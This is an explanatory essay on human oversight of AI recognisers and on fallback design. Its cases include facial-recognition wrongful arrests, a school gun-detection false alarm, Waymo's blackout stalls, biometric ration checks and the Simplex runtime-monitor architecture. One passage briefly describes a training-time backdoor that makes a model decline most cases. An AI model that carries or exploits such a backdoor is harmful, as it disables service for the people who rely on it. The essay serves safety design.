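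Tom's Hardware's *Tennessee grandmother wrongly jailed for six months, latest victim of AI-driven misidentification* reports that a Fargo detective then compared her driving licence and social media pictures with images of the suspect, and concluded from her face, build and hair that she was the thief. A judge signed a warrant on 1 July. Nobody from the Fargo police had spoken to her when US marshals arrested her at gunpoint on 14 July while she was looking after four children.

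She was in custody for 163 days, until Christmas Eve. According to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, court records indicate that part of her time in the Tennessee jail also concerned earlier, unrelated probation violations, so the match may not account for all 163 days.

One of two checks the police missed before asking for the warrant was a search using the surveillance photographs, which showed the person who had stood in the bank. Police chief Dave Zibolski admitted that Fargo detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo submitted these photographs along with the card (MPR News, *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest*, 2026). A thief can carry a card with someone else's picture, so even a perfect match would have identified only the person pictured on the card. When Fargo police finally sent the surveillance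 photographs to the state's intelligence centre, the centre returned other potential suspects, according to Sottile in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*.

The police also did not check where Lipps had been. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes and depositing Social Security cheques in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Her lawyer asked for these records once she reached North Dakota. Prosecutors told the detective about them on 12 December, and he, the prosecutor and the judge agreed to drop the charges on 23 December, but left open the possibility of refiling them.

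Detectives in West Fargo had the same search result but charged nobody, because they did not have enough evidence. The two departments differed in how they used the recogniser's result.

The police also missed a chance to discover the mistake when she was arrested. Zibolski said the county had no easy way to tell his department that someone arrested on its warrant was in custody. Lipps's lawyers say they have seen a 14 July email notifying several North Dakota officials of the arrest. She still spent more than three months in Tennessee before officers collected her. By the time she got home, she had lost her house, her car and her dog.

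Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that the detective never corroborated the match and that she did not look like the woman in the surveillance video. The city denies that he relied on the match alone or misrepresented it, but admits that it had no written policy on face recognition and gave officers no training in it, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported in early December that the city had asked the court to dismiss the case.

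### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Unlike in Lipps's case, people at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, checked the recogniser's output and judged it correctly, but armed police still came.

The county's schools use Omnilert, a recogniser that searches camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was waiting outside with friends after football practice. He had an empty crisp packet. The lawsuit that he and his friends later filed puts the alert's confidence score at 90%, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. Omnilert's own staff looked at the image and forwarded it to the school system. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official times for most of what followed:

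| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's alert reaches the school system |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The precinct sends officers, according to the lawsuit |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

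Officers with drawn guns handcuffed and searched the students, and found no weapon.

The alert was cancelled within about two minutes, and the principal contacted the officer 11 minutes after that. Fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal was sent it only to keep her informed, and under the school system's rules only the safety office should have called the police. But she received the picture on her phone, and nothing stopped her from passing it on.

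Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how she missed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reports that she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text cancelling the alert. She told them she noticed it only after the police had cleared the school grounds. The lawsuit disputes this account. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, the students' lawyer claims she overrode the cancellation. No court has ruled on the claim.

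Either way, the cancellation was only another message, which did not remove the picture from anyone's phone or block a call to the precinct. When the officers set out, they had a school's report of a weapon. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the investigators' warning that the school system loses control of an alert once the police become involved. The school system could have kept control by replacing the picture with the word "cancelled", or by having the precinct call the safety office before sending anyone. Four minutes passed between the principal's report and the dispatch, which was ample time for a one-minute call.

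The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and training staff and police twice a year. The app would show everyone the alert in the same format. Training alone is a weaker remedy because it relies on a frightened person remembering a procedure.

### Wrongly accused shoppers

Shop staff usually have even less evidence than the police. Facewatch supplies thousands of British shops with face recognition that alerts staff when it recognises someone on a watchlist. TechRadar's *‘Shaking from head to toe’* describes people whom staff wrongly accused of theft and ordered to leave. A worker who has only an alert cannot easily check an accusation about something that happened the week before while the customer is standing in front of her.

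In one case the recogniser seems to have been right, but staff stopped a woman who had walked in directly ahead of the people it had identified. Measuring only the software's errors would miss this mistake, as well as any case where a worker had wrongly put a shopper on the watchlist.

Facewatch calls such incidents exceptional and says that retailers are responsible for how their staff treat customers. The incidents may well be rare, but TechRadar's article doesn't say how many people have been wrongly accused. Splitting responsibility between Facewatch and retailers also leaves shoppers unsure whom to complain to. Some have to formally request their personal data to find out what they were accused of.

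### Requiring independent evidence

The most direct remedy is to forbid action on the match alone. Detroit accepted such a rule in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false match. Under the terms summarised by Eurasia Review, police may not build a line-up on a face match alone, and a match followed by a line-up identification is not enough to seek an arrest warrant. Detectives must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

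This rule would probably have prevented Lipps's arrest, judging by the public evidence. The only published evidence placing her in North Dakota is the match and the photo comparison that followed from it. Fargo's police told Sottile they had also taken investigative steps "independent of AI", but have not said what these showed.

A rule that requires evidence is stronger than a warning. Clearview makes its customers acknowledge that its results are not definitive. In at least five of seven wrongful arrests, police had received explicit warnings that a match does not justify an arrest, according to a 2024 American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) submission cited by Tom's Hardware. Publicity did not stop the arrests either. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023, two years after Williams sued and a year before the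 settlement.

The Detroit rule still depends on what detectives and supervisors accept as independent evidence. A detective who already believes he has the right person may look for evidence that supports the match and stop when he finds some. Almost anyone's records contain something that looks suspicious. The rule would work better if it also required him to look for evidence against the match, such as an alibi, before seeking the warrant. Even when police have the right name, the rule will sometimes prevent an arrest because they have too little other evidence. No published comparison shows how many wrongful arrests the rule has prevented in Detroit or how many offenders it has left free.

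### Judging before seeing the answer

Another remedy is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*, along with designs that made people wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so an owner should expect complaints from staff.

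Combining judgements also works better when they are made separately. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) averaged trained examiners' ratings with an algorithm's scores. One examiner combined with the best algorithm was more accurate than two examiners combined. The examiner and the algorithm had judged the faces independently, so their errors could partly cancel out.

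The bank can easily have the clerk check the transfer, the account history and the payee, and record "release" or "refuse", before seeing the score. If the clerk's decision and the score disagree, a colleague looks at the case or someone calls the customer. The clerk has to examine every case properly, which takes longer than glancing at a number.

Hiding the recogniser's judgement from the reviewer is harder with a face search or a gun alert, because the reviewer sees the image only because the recogniser selected it. The owner can hide the score but not the selection. Mixing in images that the recogniser did not flag partly solves this, since the reviewer can no longer assume that each one is an alert. This adds work and delay, so it suits an investigation that can wait until tomorrow better than a possible gun at a school.

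### Fewer alerts, and fewer people receiving them

Reviewers also miss more threats when real threats are very rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of the target objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of Omnilert alerts in Baltimore County required a call to the police, so a reviewer there who cancelled every alert would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every gun.

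Raising the threshold would reduce alerts, but the system would also miss more guns. Omnilert says it sends anything that could be a firearm to a person, because missing a real gun is the worst outcome. CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that the same system did not detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. Because real weapons are rare, airport software inserts pictures of weapons into some X-ray images of luggage, which keeps the screeners alert and measures how many they miss. A school system could send its reviewers similar test images, provided nobody outside the review team could receive them.

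The number of alerts does not seem to have been the problem at Kenwood. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day, which would take each reviewer 24 minutes at two minutes per alert, and the reviewers on duty that evening cancelled the alert quickly and correctly. Sending unreviewed alerts only to the people who decide on them would be more useful than reducing the number of alerts. The principal would then have heard nothing, or only that the safety office had dealt with a false alarm.

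If a gun is real, a two-minute delay in telling the principal leaves her less time to lock the doors. The school system could reduce the delay by letting her lock the building on an unreviewed alert, but not call the police until the alert has been reviewed. A mistaken lockdown frightens people, but a mistaken call to the police can lead officers to point guns at them.

### Two people

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act prohibits anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, typically without their active involvement. The requirement was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has moved it to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*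 (2026) lists that date among the new ones for high-risk systems.

The article does not cover a system that only checks a face against the photograph on a badge. EU or national law can also exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the requirement on the ground that it is disproportionate. This exemption could remove the second reviewer in some of the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

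Two reviewers give independent opinions only if the software hides each reviewer's answer from the other. Howard's volunteers followed a person's label as readily as a computer's, so a second reviewer who can see that a colleague has confirmed the match will probably lean towards confirming it too.

Two careful reviewers would not have saved Lipps, because Article 14(5) would only have required them to confirm the identification. They might both have agreed, correctly, that she resembled the woman on the fake card, without having to check whether that woman was the thief or where Lipps was in April. At Kenwood, three people had rejected the alert before the principal reported it. A two-confirmation rule could have helped there only if the precinct had refused to send officers without both confirmations.

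### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows them only where a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. A company might try to avoid these limits by having an employee approve whatever the machine suggests.

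In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. The applicant asked how the score had been calculated, but SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely supplied the score while the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

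The Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the law, because the lender would be unable to explain the score behind its decision, and the agency that could explain it would not count as having made a decision.

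A company that sells fraud scores to banks could be in the same position if the banks nearly always follow the scores and a refusal affects the customer seriously enough. A single blocked transfer is less clearly serious enough than a refused loan. The ruling does not apply directly to the police, whose use of personal data falls under a separate EU directive, or to British shops and banks, because Britain had left the EU before the ruling.

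The judges did not define how much reliance is too much. A low override rate does not prove that clerks rely on the score too much, because they will also agree with a score that is usually right. A bank could learn more by hiding the score in a random 5% of cases and comparing the decisions. If clerks refuse 60% of high-scoring transfers when they can see the score and 20% when they cannot, seeing the score accounts for two-thirds of the refusals in the first group. The bank could then check which group of decisions was more often right.

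### People also make mistakes without a machine

Defenders of recognisers reply that people make many of these mistakes unaided, and the evidence on faces supports them. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. They matched faces no better than students did, and experienced officers did no better than new ones. A guard who compares a visitor with a badge photograph will make similar mistakes, although an impostor would also need a badge.

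Switching off the recogniser could increase the number of errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people generally did better with AI than without it, and the Swedish radiologists found more cancers when they used it. Shop staff accused innocent customers long before they had face-recognition cameras, and witnesses have also picked the wrong person from line-ups without AI.

Searching a large gallery of photos creates mistakes that unaided people would hardly ever make. No witness in Fargo would have named a woman in Tennessee whom nobody there had ever met. Clearview could suggest her because a gallery that large will often contain a close lookalike. The police need much stronger evidence against a person they find this way than against someone a bank employee saw at the counter, yet the resemblance can make them feel they need less.

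## Fallback paths that work without the model

A guard can take over from a face recogniser only if she has a staff list she can still read, a way to open the door and enough time for everyone in the queue. A bank's clerks need payment records that still load and enough colleagues to go through them. Before relying on a fallback, an owner can check it against five requirements:

- It shares no sensor, network, power supply or data with the recogniser.
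- It can handle everyone at once, because an outage sends everyone to it.
- It is about as hard to deceive as the recogniser.
- People whom the recogniser fails can use it.
- Staff use it or test it regularly.

Parts that a recogniser shares with its fallback can matter more than the fallback's own reliability. Suppose the recogniser is out of service for 8.8 hours a year and the fallback is broken 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down together for about five minutes a year. If one recogniser outage in ten also disables the fallback because both use the same power supply, that time rises to almost an hour. A more reliable fallback would hardly reduce it, but a separate battery could remove most of it.

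Shared data is easier to overlook than a shared power supply. A badge reader that checks each badge against a remote server stops working when the network fails, but one that stores the staff list can keep working. At the bank, a rule that releases small payments to familiar payees needs a record of past payees. If that record is in the database that supplies the recogniser's features, a database fault stops both the rule and the recogniser.

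### A second model as the fallback

A second recogniser is a tempting fallback because it keeps the decision automatic. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the payment company Trustly does this in its fraud checks. The main model uses data from customers' banks, and any bank may fail to supply it, so Trustly trained another model for each group of features that could go missing, without that group. If the main model is slow to respond, the software can retry or use another model's score. If none of them responds, a much smaller model inside the payment application scores the payment.

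This suits missing data, because Trustly can measure in advance how well each model performs without the missing features. On a standard measure of fraud detection, the largest gap between the main model and an ordinary fallback was about 9%, compared with 58% for the small built-in model. The number of possible fallback models roughly doubles with each extra group of features, so Polleti and colleagues recommend keeping only a few that perform well.

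Fallback models give much weaker protection against wrong answers. Those that learned from the same past frauds as the main model will probably miss the same new fraud. The small model built into the payment application covers severe outages in which only that application's server is still running. A fault in the application would stop this model too.

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, cites experience with the same problem in nuclear plants, where the main concern about common-cause failure is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to build the backup differently. Two face recognisers from different suppliers differ only slightly in this sense, since a dirty lens defeats both and an employee's twin may well fool both. A badge reader differs much more because it does not examine the face.

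### Who triggers the fallback

Something has to detect that the recogniser has failed. If the recogniser does this itself, the same fault can produce a wrong answer and suppress the warning about it. The reject option has this weakness because it relies on the recogniser's own score.

A model may also fail to choose the fallback even when it can identify the correct category. *Lost in the Fallback* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that pick one option from a list, such as the department that should handle a request. Each list had 15 ordinary options and a fallback named "Other". The researchers tested every text with two versions of the list. In one, the correct category had its own option, and in the other, the rules assigned it to "Other".

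The model Intern-Decision had correctly classified 329 of 500 questions in a separate test. On those 329, it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option, but only 23.1% of the time when the right choice was "Other". Another model still made such errors when the researchers told it the correct category.

When Intern-Decision only named the category and a fixed table picked the option, it handled both versions of a question correctly 65.8% of the time, compared with 21.0% when it picked the option itself. These figures come from text models, and another model got almost everything right in an easier test, so they can't be used to predict how a face recogniser would behave. They still suggest that ordinary code should control the switch wherever possible.

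The main ways to trigger a fallback without relying on the recogniser's own report are a user's choice, a timer and an independent sensor. An employee refused at the door knows who she is, so she can press "use badge" without anyone diagnosing the fault. A timer switches to the fallback when the recogniser doesn't answer in time. An independent sensor might be a badge detector, which triggers the fallback when the camera identifies an employee but nobody at the door is carrying that employee's badge.

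| Trigger | Recogniser crashes | It refuses an employee | It accepts a stranger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's own score | Misses it | Detects it, if a low score leads to the fallback | Misses it | One fault can disable the answer and the warning |
| User's choice | Detects it | Detects it | Misses it, since the stranger won't complain | An impostor can choose the fallback too |
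| Timer | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it | Anyone who cuts the cable starts the fallback |
| Badge detector | Misses it, unless it also monitors the server | Detects it, if she has her badge | Detects it, if he has no badge | Employees forget their badges |

A timer and a user's choice are easy to add and cover most outages and false rejects. Of these fallbacks, only an independent sensor helps when the recogniser wrongly accepts an input with high confidence, and it has to report before the lock releases.

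### The Simplex design

Control engineers have a standard way to let an unproven program run a machine while a simpler one stands ready to take over. They call it the Simplex architecture, and *GURU* credits it to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers while the machines were running. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts:

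- The high-performance controller does the job well and may be learned. Nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The high-assurance controller is designed to keep the machine stable and safe, even if it does the job less well.
- The decision module monitors the machine and the actions that the high-performance controller proposes, and switches controllers when it detects danger.

The safe controller does not need to do everything that the model-based controller does, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this difference as fundamental to the design. A program that can only stop a vehicle is much easier to verify than one that can drive it across a city.

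The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose an automated cart travels at 10 metres per second and its brakes reduce its speed by 5 metres per second every second. With speed v and braking rate a, its stopping distance is:

v² / (2a) = 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

If the decision module checks the cart ten times a second, the cart covers another metre between checks. The module therefore has to brake when an obstacle is 11 metres away, even if the learned controller was about to steer round it. Braking at 9 metres would be too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes more generally that a good switching rule depends on knowing which states the safe controller can still recover from. A poor rule makes the cart brake constantly or too late.

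Once a door's lock releases, nothing like braking can stop the action, so the check has to come first. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes such a check. A learned model ranks the possible movements, and a fixed rule that the model cannot override removes any that would exceed the robot's physical limits. If no movement is left, the robot stops, then tries backing up, then replans, and finally calls a person.

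In 600 simulated runs, the full system completed its tasks 7 percentage points more often than the fixed rule alone, so the learned model was useful even though it had no authority over safety. The work comes from a robotics company and does not yet cover every stage of its test plan. Zhong and colleagues also say that the rule enforces only the limits written into it and does not protect against hazards that the rule's model of the robot leaves out.

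The bank's fixed rule for large transfers to new payees likewise limits what a confidently wrong score can release, provided the recogniser cannot override the rule. It does not detect the error either.

The rule also has to be simpler than the recogniser it checks. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) note in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that many of the safeguards developers add to language models are themselves learned and make errors.

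### Getting in and out of a building

At the staff entrance, owners can choose from several old and well-understood fallbacks:

| Way in | What it needs | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal key | Nothing else | Slow, if one key holder has to admit everyone | People lose and copy keys, and the lock keeps no record |
| Mechanical push-button lock | Nothing else | A few seconds each | Everyone shares a code, and former employees remember it |
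| PIN keypad | The door controller and power | A few seconds each | Colleagues can watch or borrow a PIN |
| Badge reader with a stored list | Its own battery | A few seconds each | The list becomes out of date, and thieves can use stolen badges |
| Guard with a printed list | Enough light to read it | Minutes each | People often misjudge unfamiliar faces |

A keypad often connects to the same door controller as the camera, in which case it works when the recognition server is down but not when the controller is. A key cylinder that draws back the latch mechanically works in both cases and also opens a fail-secure lock during a power cut. A sensible arrangement might be a badge reader for most outages and a few keys for the rest.

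The law gives the owner little choice about how people get out. The International Building Code, which most American states have adopted in some form, generally requires that people be able to open an exit door from the inside without a key, special knowledge or effort. Britain's Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005 requires that anyone who may need an emergency door be able to open it easily and immediately. An exit that opened only for a recognised face would break both rules, because a visitor who had never enrolled could not leave.

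The American code also regulates exits where a sensor releases an electric lock when someone approaches. The lock must release if the sensor loses power. A manual button next to the door must also cut power to the lock directly, independently of the other electronics, and keep the door unlocked for at least 30 seconds. The button therefore works even if the software has crashed while holding the lock shut. The code makes exceptions for places such as prisons and some hospital units, and local versions differ, so owners have to check which rules apply to their building.

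### A desk built for 2% of users

An independent fallback can still fail if too many people need it at once. Suppose 1,000 employees arrive between 8:30 and 9:30, and the recogniser normally sends 2% of them to a desk. The guard there takes two minutes to check each person, so she can handle 30 an hour. On a normal morning she checks 20 people, which takes 40 minutes.

If people arrive at random and some checks take longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait before the check begins:

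wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here s is the average time per check and ρ is the share of the hour the guard is busy. If s is two minutes and ρ is two-thirds, people wait about four minutes. The formula only works when ρ is below 1, because above that the queue keeps growing for as long as people arrive.

| Share sent to the desk | People in the hour | Guard's workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 67% | An average wait of about 4 minutes |
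| 2.7% | 27 | 90% | An average wait of about 18 minutes |
| 4% | 40 | 133% | 10 people still waiting after the hour |
| 100% | 1,000 | 3,333% | 970 people still waiting, and 32 more hours to clear them |

Even a partial failure could overload the desk. A dirty lens or a poor software update would be enough if it raised the share of people sent there from 2% to 4%. In a complete outage, the company would need 34 guards to clear 1,000 people in the hour, and most of them would have nothing to do on other mornings. A badge reader that takes three seconds per person could admit 1,200 an hour, so the company could keep the desk for people without badges.

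A bank can't shorten its clerks' calls to customers this way, but it can reduce the number of calls by keeping the clerks for large payments to new payees. The bank has to set the order of priority in advance, or the clerks will start with whichever payments arrived first.

### Driverless taxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Waymo then paused its service and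 directed the taxis to pull over and park.

Waymo introduced these checks when it was running fewer vehicles, and says they had worked in smaller power cuts. A short test would have missed the problem that arose in this outage. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, testified that the taxis coped with the early stages but had difficulty as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports.

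Evidence from a March 2026 city hearing supports Waymo's explanation but shows more serious effects than the company first described. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, instead reports more than 1,500 stalled taxis. If the underlying data is a count of stoppages, the number of taxis may be lower, because one taxi can stop several times.

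According to SFCTA, people had to retrieve taxis by hand at least 63 times. Stalled taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the power cut. Waymo had told the state regulator in January that its taxis obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

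Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too, at a time when the vehicles and the dispatchers needed help for the same reason. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the line 31 times and that emergency staff waited 53 minutes on one call.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also affected mobile networks. A taxi without a connection cannot contact remote staff, however many are available. Waymo's account attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention the networks, so it's unclear how many stoppages each caused. At the hearing, the company declined to give its ratio of remote staff to taxis, so outsiders cannot work out how many staff would have been enough.

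Adding staff might not have cleared the streets proportionally faster. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so workers may have had to free certain vehicles before others. A system that handles each request separately will not find that order.

According to Wang, Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so taxis at dark signals don't need to ask for help. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check when traffic is least normal. The message also still has to reach the taxis over a network. Waymo has published no test of how this works in an outage of the same size.

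### People the recogniser fails every day

Some people need the fallback even when every machine is working. *Failures in Face Recognition* (Schneier, 2025) cites interviews in *Wired* with people whose faces differ from those the engineers considered. Some could not get public services because face checks rejected them, and others had trouble with financial services. Schneier, a security specialist, says engineers should consider a wider range of faces, but also calls for backup systems that are easy to use.

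NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require a backup to biometrics for online access to US government systems: "An alternative non-biometric authentication option SHALL always be provided to the subscriber." The guidelines also accept a face or fingerprint only together with a physical device the user holds. One reason is that a face is not a secret, since anyone can photograph it. Another is that a published false match rate does not account for deliberate impersonation.

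NIST requires a false match rate of at most one in 10,000 for every demographic group, and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. A recogniser that met both could still refuse 49 of 1,000 genuine users on their first attempt. If the software can detect photographs and masks, it may allow ten failed attempts in a row, and must then impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt. After at most 100 failures, it must disable the recogniser and offer another method if one is available. Few users would keep trying that long, so they need to be able to choose the other method from the start.

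These rules do not cover doors, but their reasoning applies to them too. An employer who installs a face recogniser without a badge reader will lock out the same few people every morning.

An alternative is useless if people cannot use it. Brown notes in *A biometric system can be accurate and still fail an accessibility test* that some people never reach the comparison because the camera or scanner cannot get a usable image of them. The usual error rates exclude these failures. He cites a 2026 review of 23 studies of financial apps used by people with visual impairments. Authentication caused difficulties in 18 of the studies, and some users lost their privacy because they needed a sighted person to help them log in and pay.

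Brown suggests measuring how often the system offers an alternative, how long the alternative takes and how many people complete it without help. An alternative that starts with a 20-minute call to customer support is hardly equivalent to a two-second scan. His article is an opinion piece and does not test these measures, but the system's owner could collect most of them from existing logs.

### Fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand

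Refusing someone at an office door usually delays them by a few minutes. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) measured what happened when people in the Indian state of Jharkhand had to pass a biometric check to get food. Households there collect subsidised grain from ration shops, and the state was introducing fingerprint checks against Aadhaar, India's national identity database. The researchers randomly assigned 132 sub-districts to receive the checks earlier or later. The programme covered about 15 million people.

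The government hoped to reduce leakage, meaning grain it supplies that never reaches the entitled households. The checks alone did not reduce it. The average household received about as much as before, and collecting the grain became slightly more costly. But households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, a little under a quarter of the total, lost about 10% of the value of their benefits.

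The checks probably failed to reduce leakage because impostors were not its main cause. Shopkeepers could still give genuine customers less than their full ration, because a fingerprint check confirms who came to the shop but not how much grain they received.

In 2017, the state also began using the machines' records to work out how much unsold grain each shop should have, and sent the shops less grain. Leakage then fell sharply, but roughly a fifth to a third of the reduction in supply came out of households' rations. This part of the evidence is weaker because the change happened everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group.

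A more accurate recogniser would not have helped the households without a linked number, because the machine had nothing to compare their fingerprints with. They needed a shopkeeper who could accept the ration card alone, as shopkeepers in the comparison areas still could. The study does not show how much of the harm came from failed fingerprint matches among people who had linked a number.

### When attackers prefer the fallback

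An easy fallback also attracts people who should not get in. Suppose the recogniser accepts one stranger in 10,000, but the desk admits one in 20 strangers who say the camera isn't working for them. A stranger who knows this will go to the desk, where his chance of getting in would still be one in 20 even if the recogniser were ten times more accurate.

Attackers may be able to trigger the fallback without an outage, by making the model decline cases. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) showed in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* that someone who tampers with a model's training can later make it decline most cases.

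A fallback can be as strong as the recogniser if it limits the number of attempts. NIST allows no more than ten wrong PINs in a row. With ten guesses at a random four-digit PIN, a thief has a 0.1% chance of unlocking a stolen device. If his face had an independent one in 10,000 chance of matching on each of 100 attempts, he would have about a 1% chance of unlocking it. Real PINs are weaker than random ones because many people choose the same few, so NIST recommends blocking common choices.

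A human fallback also needs firm rules. A clerk who takes over from a fraud recogniser should call the customer on the number the bank already has, never on one supplied with the request. The bank can also set a lower payment limit during an outage and raise an alarm when the share of people using the fallback suddenly increases.

Such limits are reasonable for a day or two but unfair to people who always use the fallback. An employee whom the camera never recognises should not have permanently restricted access. Brown would give her a different method of equal strength, such as a badge with a PIN, and keep the tighter limits for temporary arrangements.

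### Keeping the fallback in working order

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber-security agencies, joined agencies from five other countries in publishing guidance on AI in operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Its definition of operational technology includes physical access control, so it covers an electronic staff entrance.

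Under the guidance, owners should make sure any process that uses AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation. They should set thresholds for returning to a system without AI, such as a minimum quality for the AI's output. They should also add plans for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing safety and incident procedures. When buying equipment, they should ask for control over when to disable its AI features, and ask whether it can run without a constant internet connection.

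CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise limiting how far AI actively controls equipment without human involvement, and say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions. They warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to operate equipment manually when the AI fails. The guidance is voluntary and leaves each owner to choose the thresholds.

Regular testing finds broken equipment as well as maintaining skills. Suppose a backup keypad breaks about once every five years, and nobody notices until someone tries to use it. With one test a year, a broken keypad goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so it is out of service about 10% of the time. With monthly tests, that falls to about 1%.

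Ordinary use does little to test a fallback that rarely runs. Trustly's fallback, a built-in fraud model, scores fewer than one payment in ten million. The company handles millions of payments a month, so the model may go months without scoring a live one. Trustly could also run it on a sample of ordinary payments and compare its scores with the main model's, without acting on the fallback's scores.

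People need practice under realistic conditions, which is why Cloudflare held its emergency-access drill. At the staff entrance, the owner could switch off the recogniser one ordinary morning a month, at first during a quiet hour and later at nine o'clock too. The guard would learn how long the queue gets, and employees who had left their badges at home would discover this while someone was there to let them in.

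## Choosing between automatic action, a hold and advice

An owner with a working fallback still has to choose which cases the recogniser should decide alone. Under the reject option, the recogniser passes cases that score below a threshold to a person. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow showed how to set that threshold by comparing the harm from a wrong answer with the harm from declining to answer.

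### Chow's rule

Chow's rule counts a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a declined case as a smaller loss, c. If the likeliest label has a probability m of being right, answering costs 1 − m on average. The recogniser should therefore answer only if 1 − m is less than c, or:

m > 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two labels and c = 0.2. The recogniser answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and otherwise declines. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to "yes", so the recogniser only has to judge correctly whether the probability is above or below each threshold.

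The penalty for declining can also vary from case to case, as in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, delaying a house purchase on completion day harms the customer much more than delaying a birthday present.

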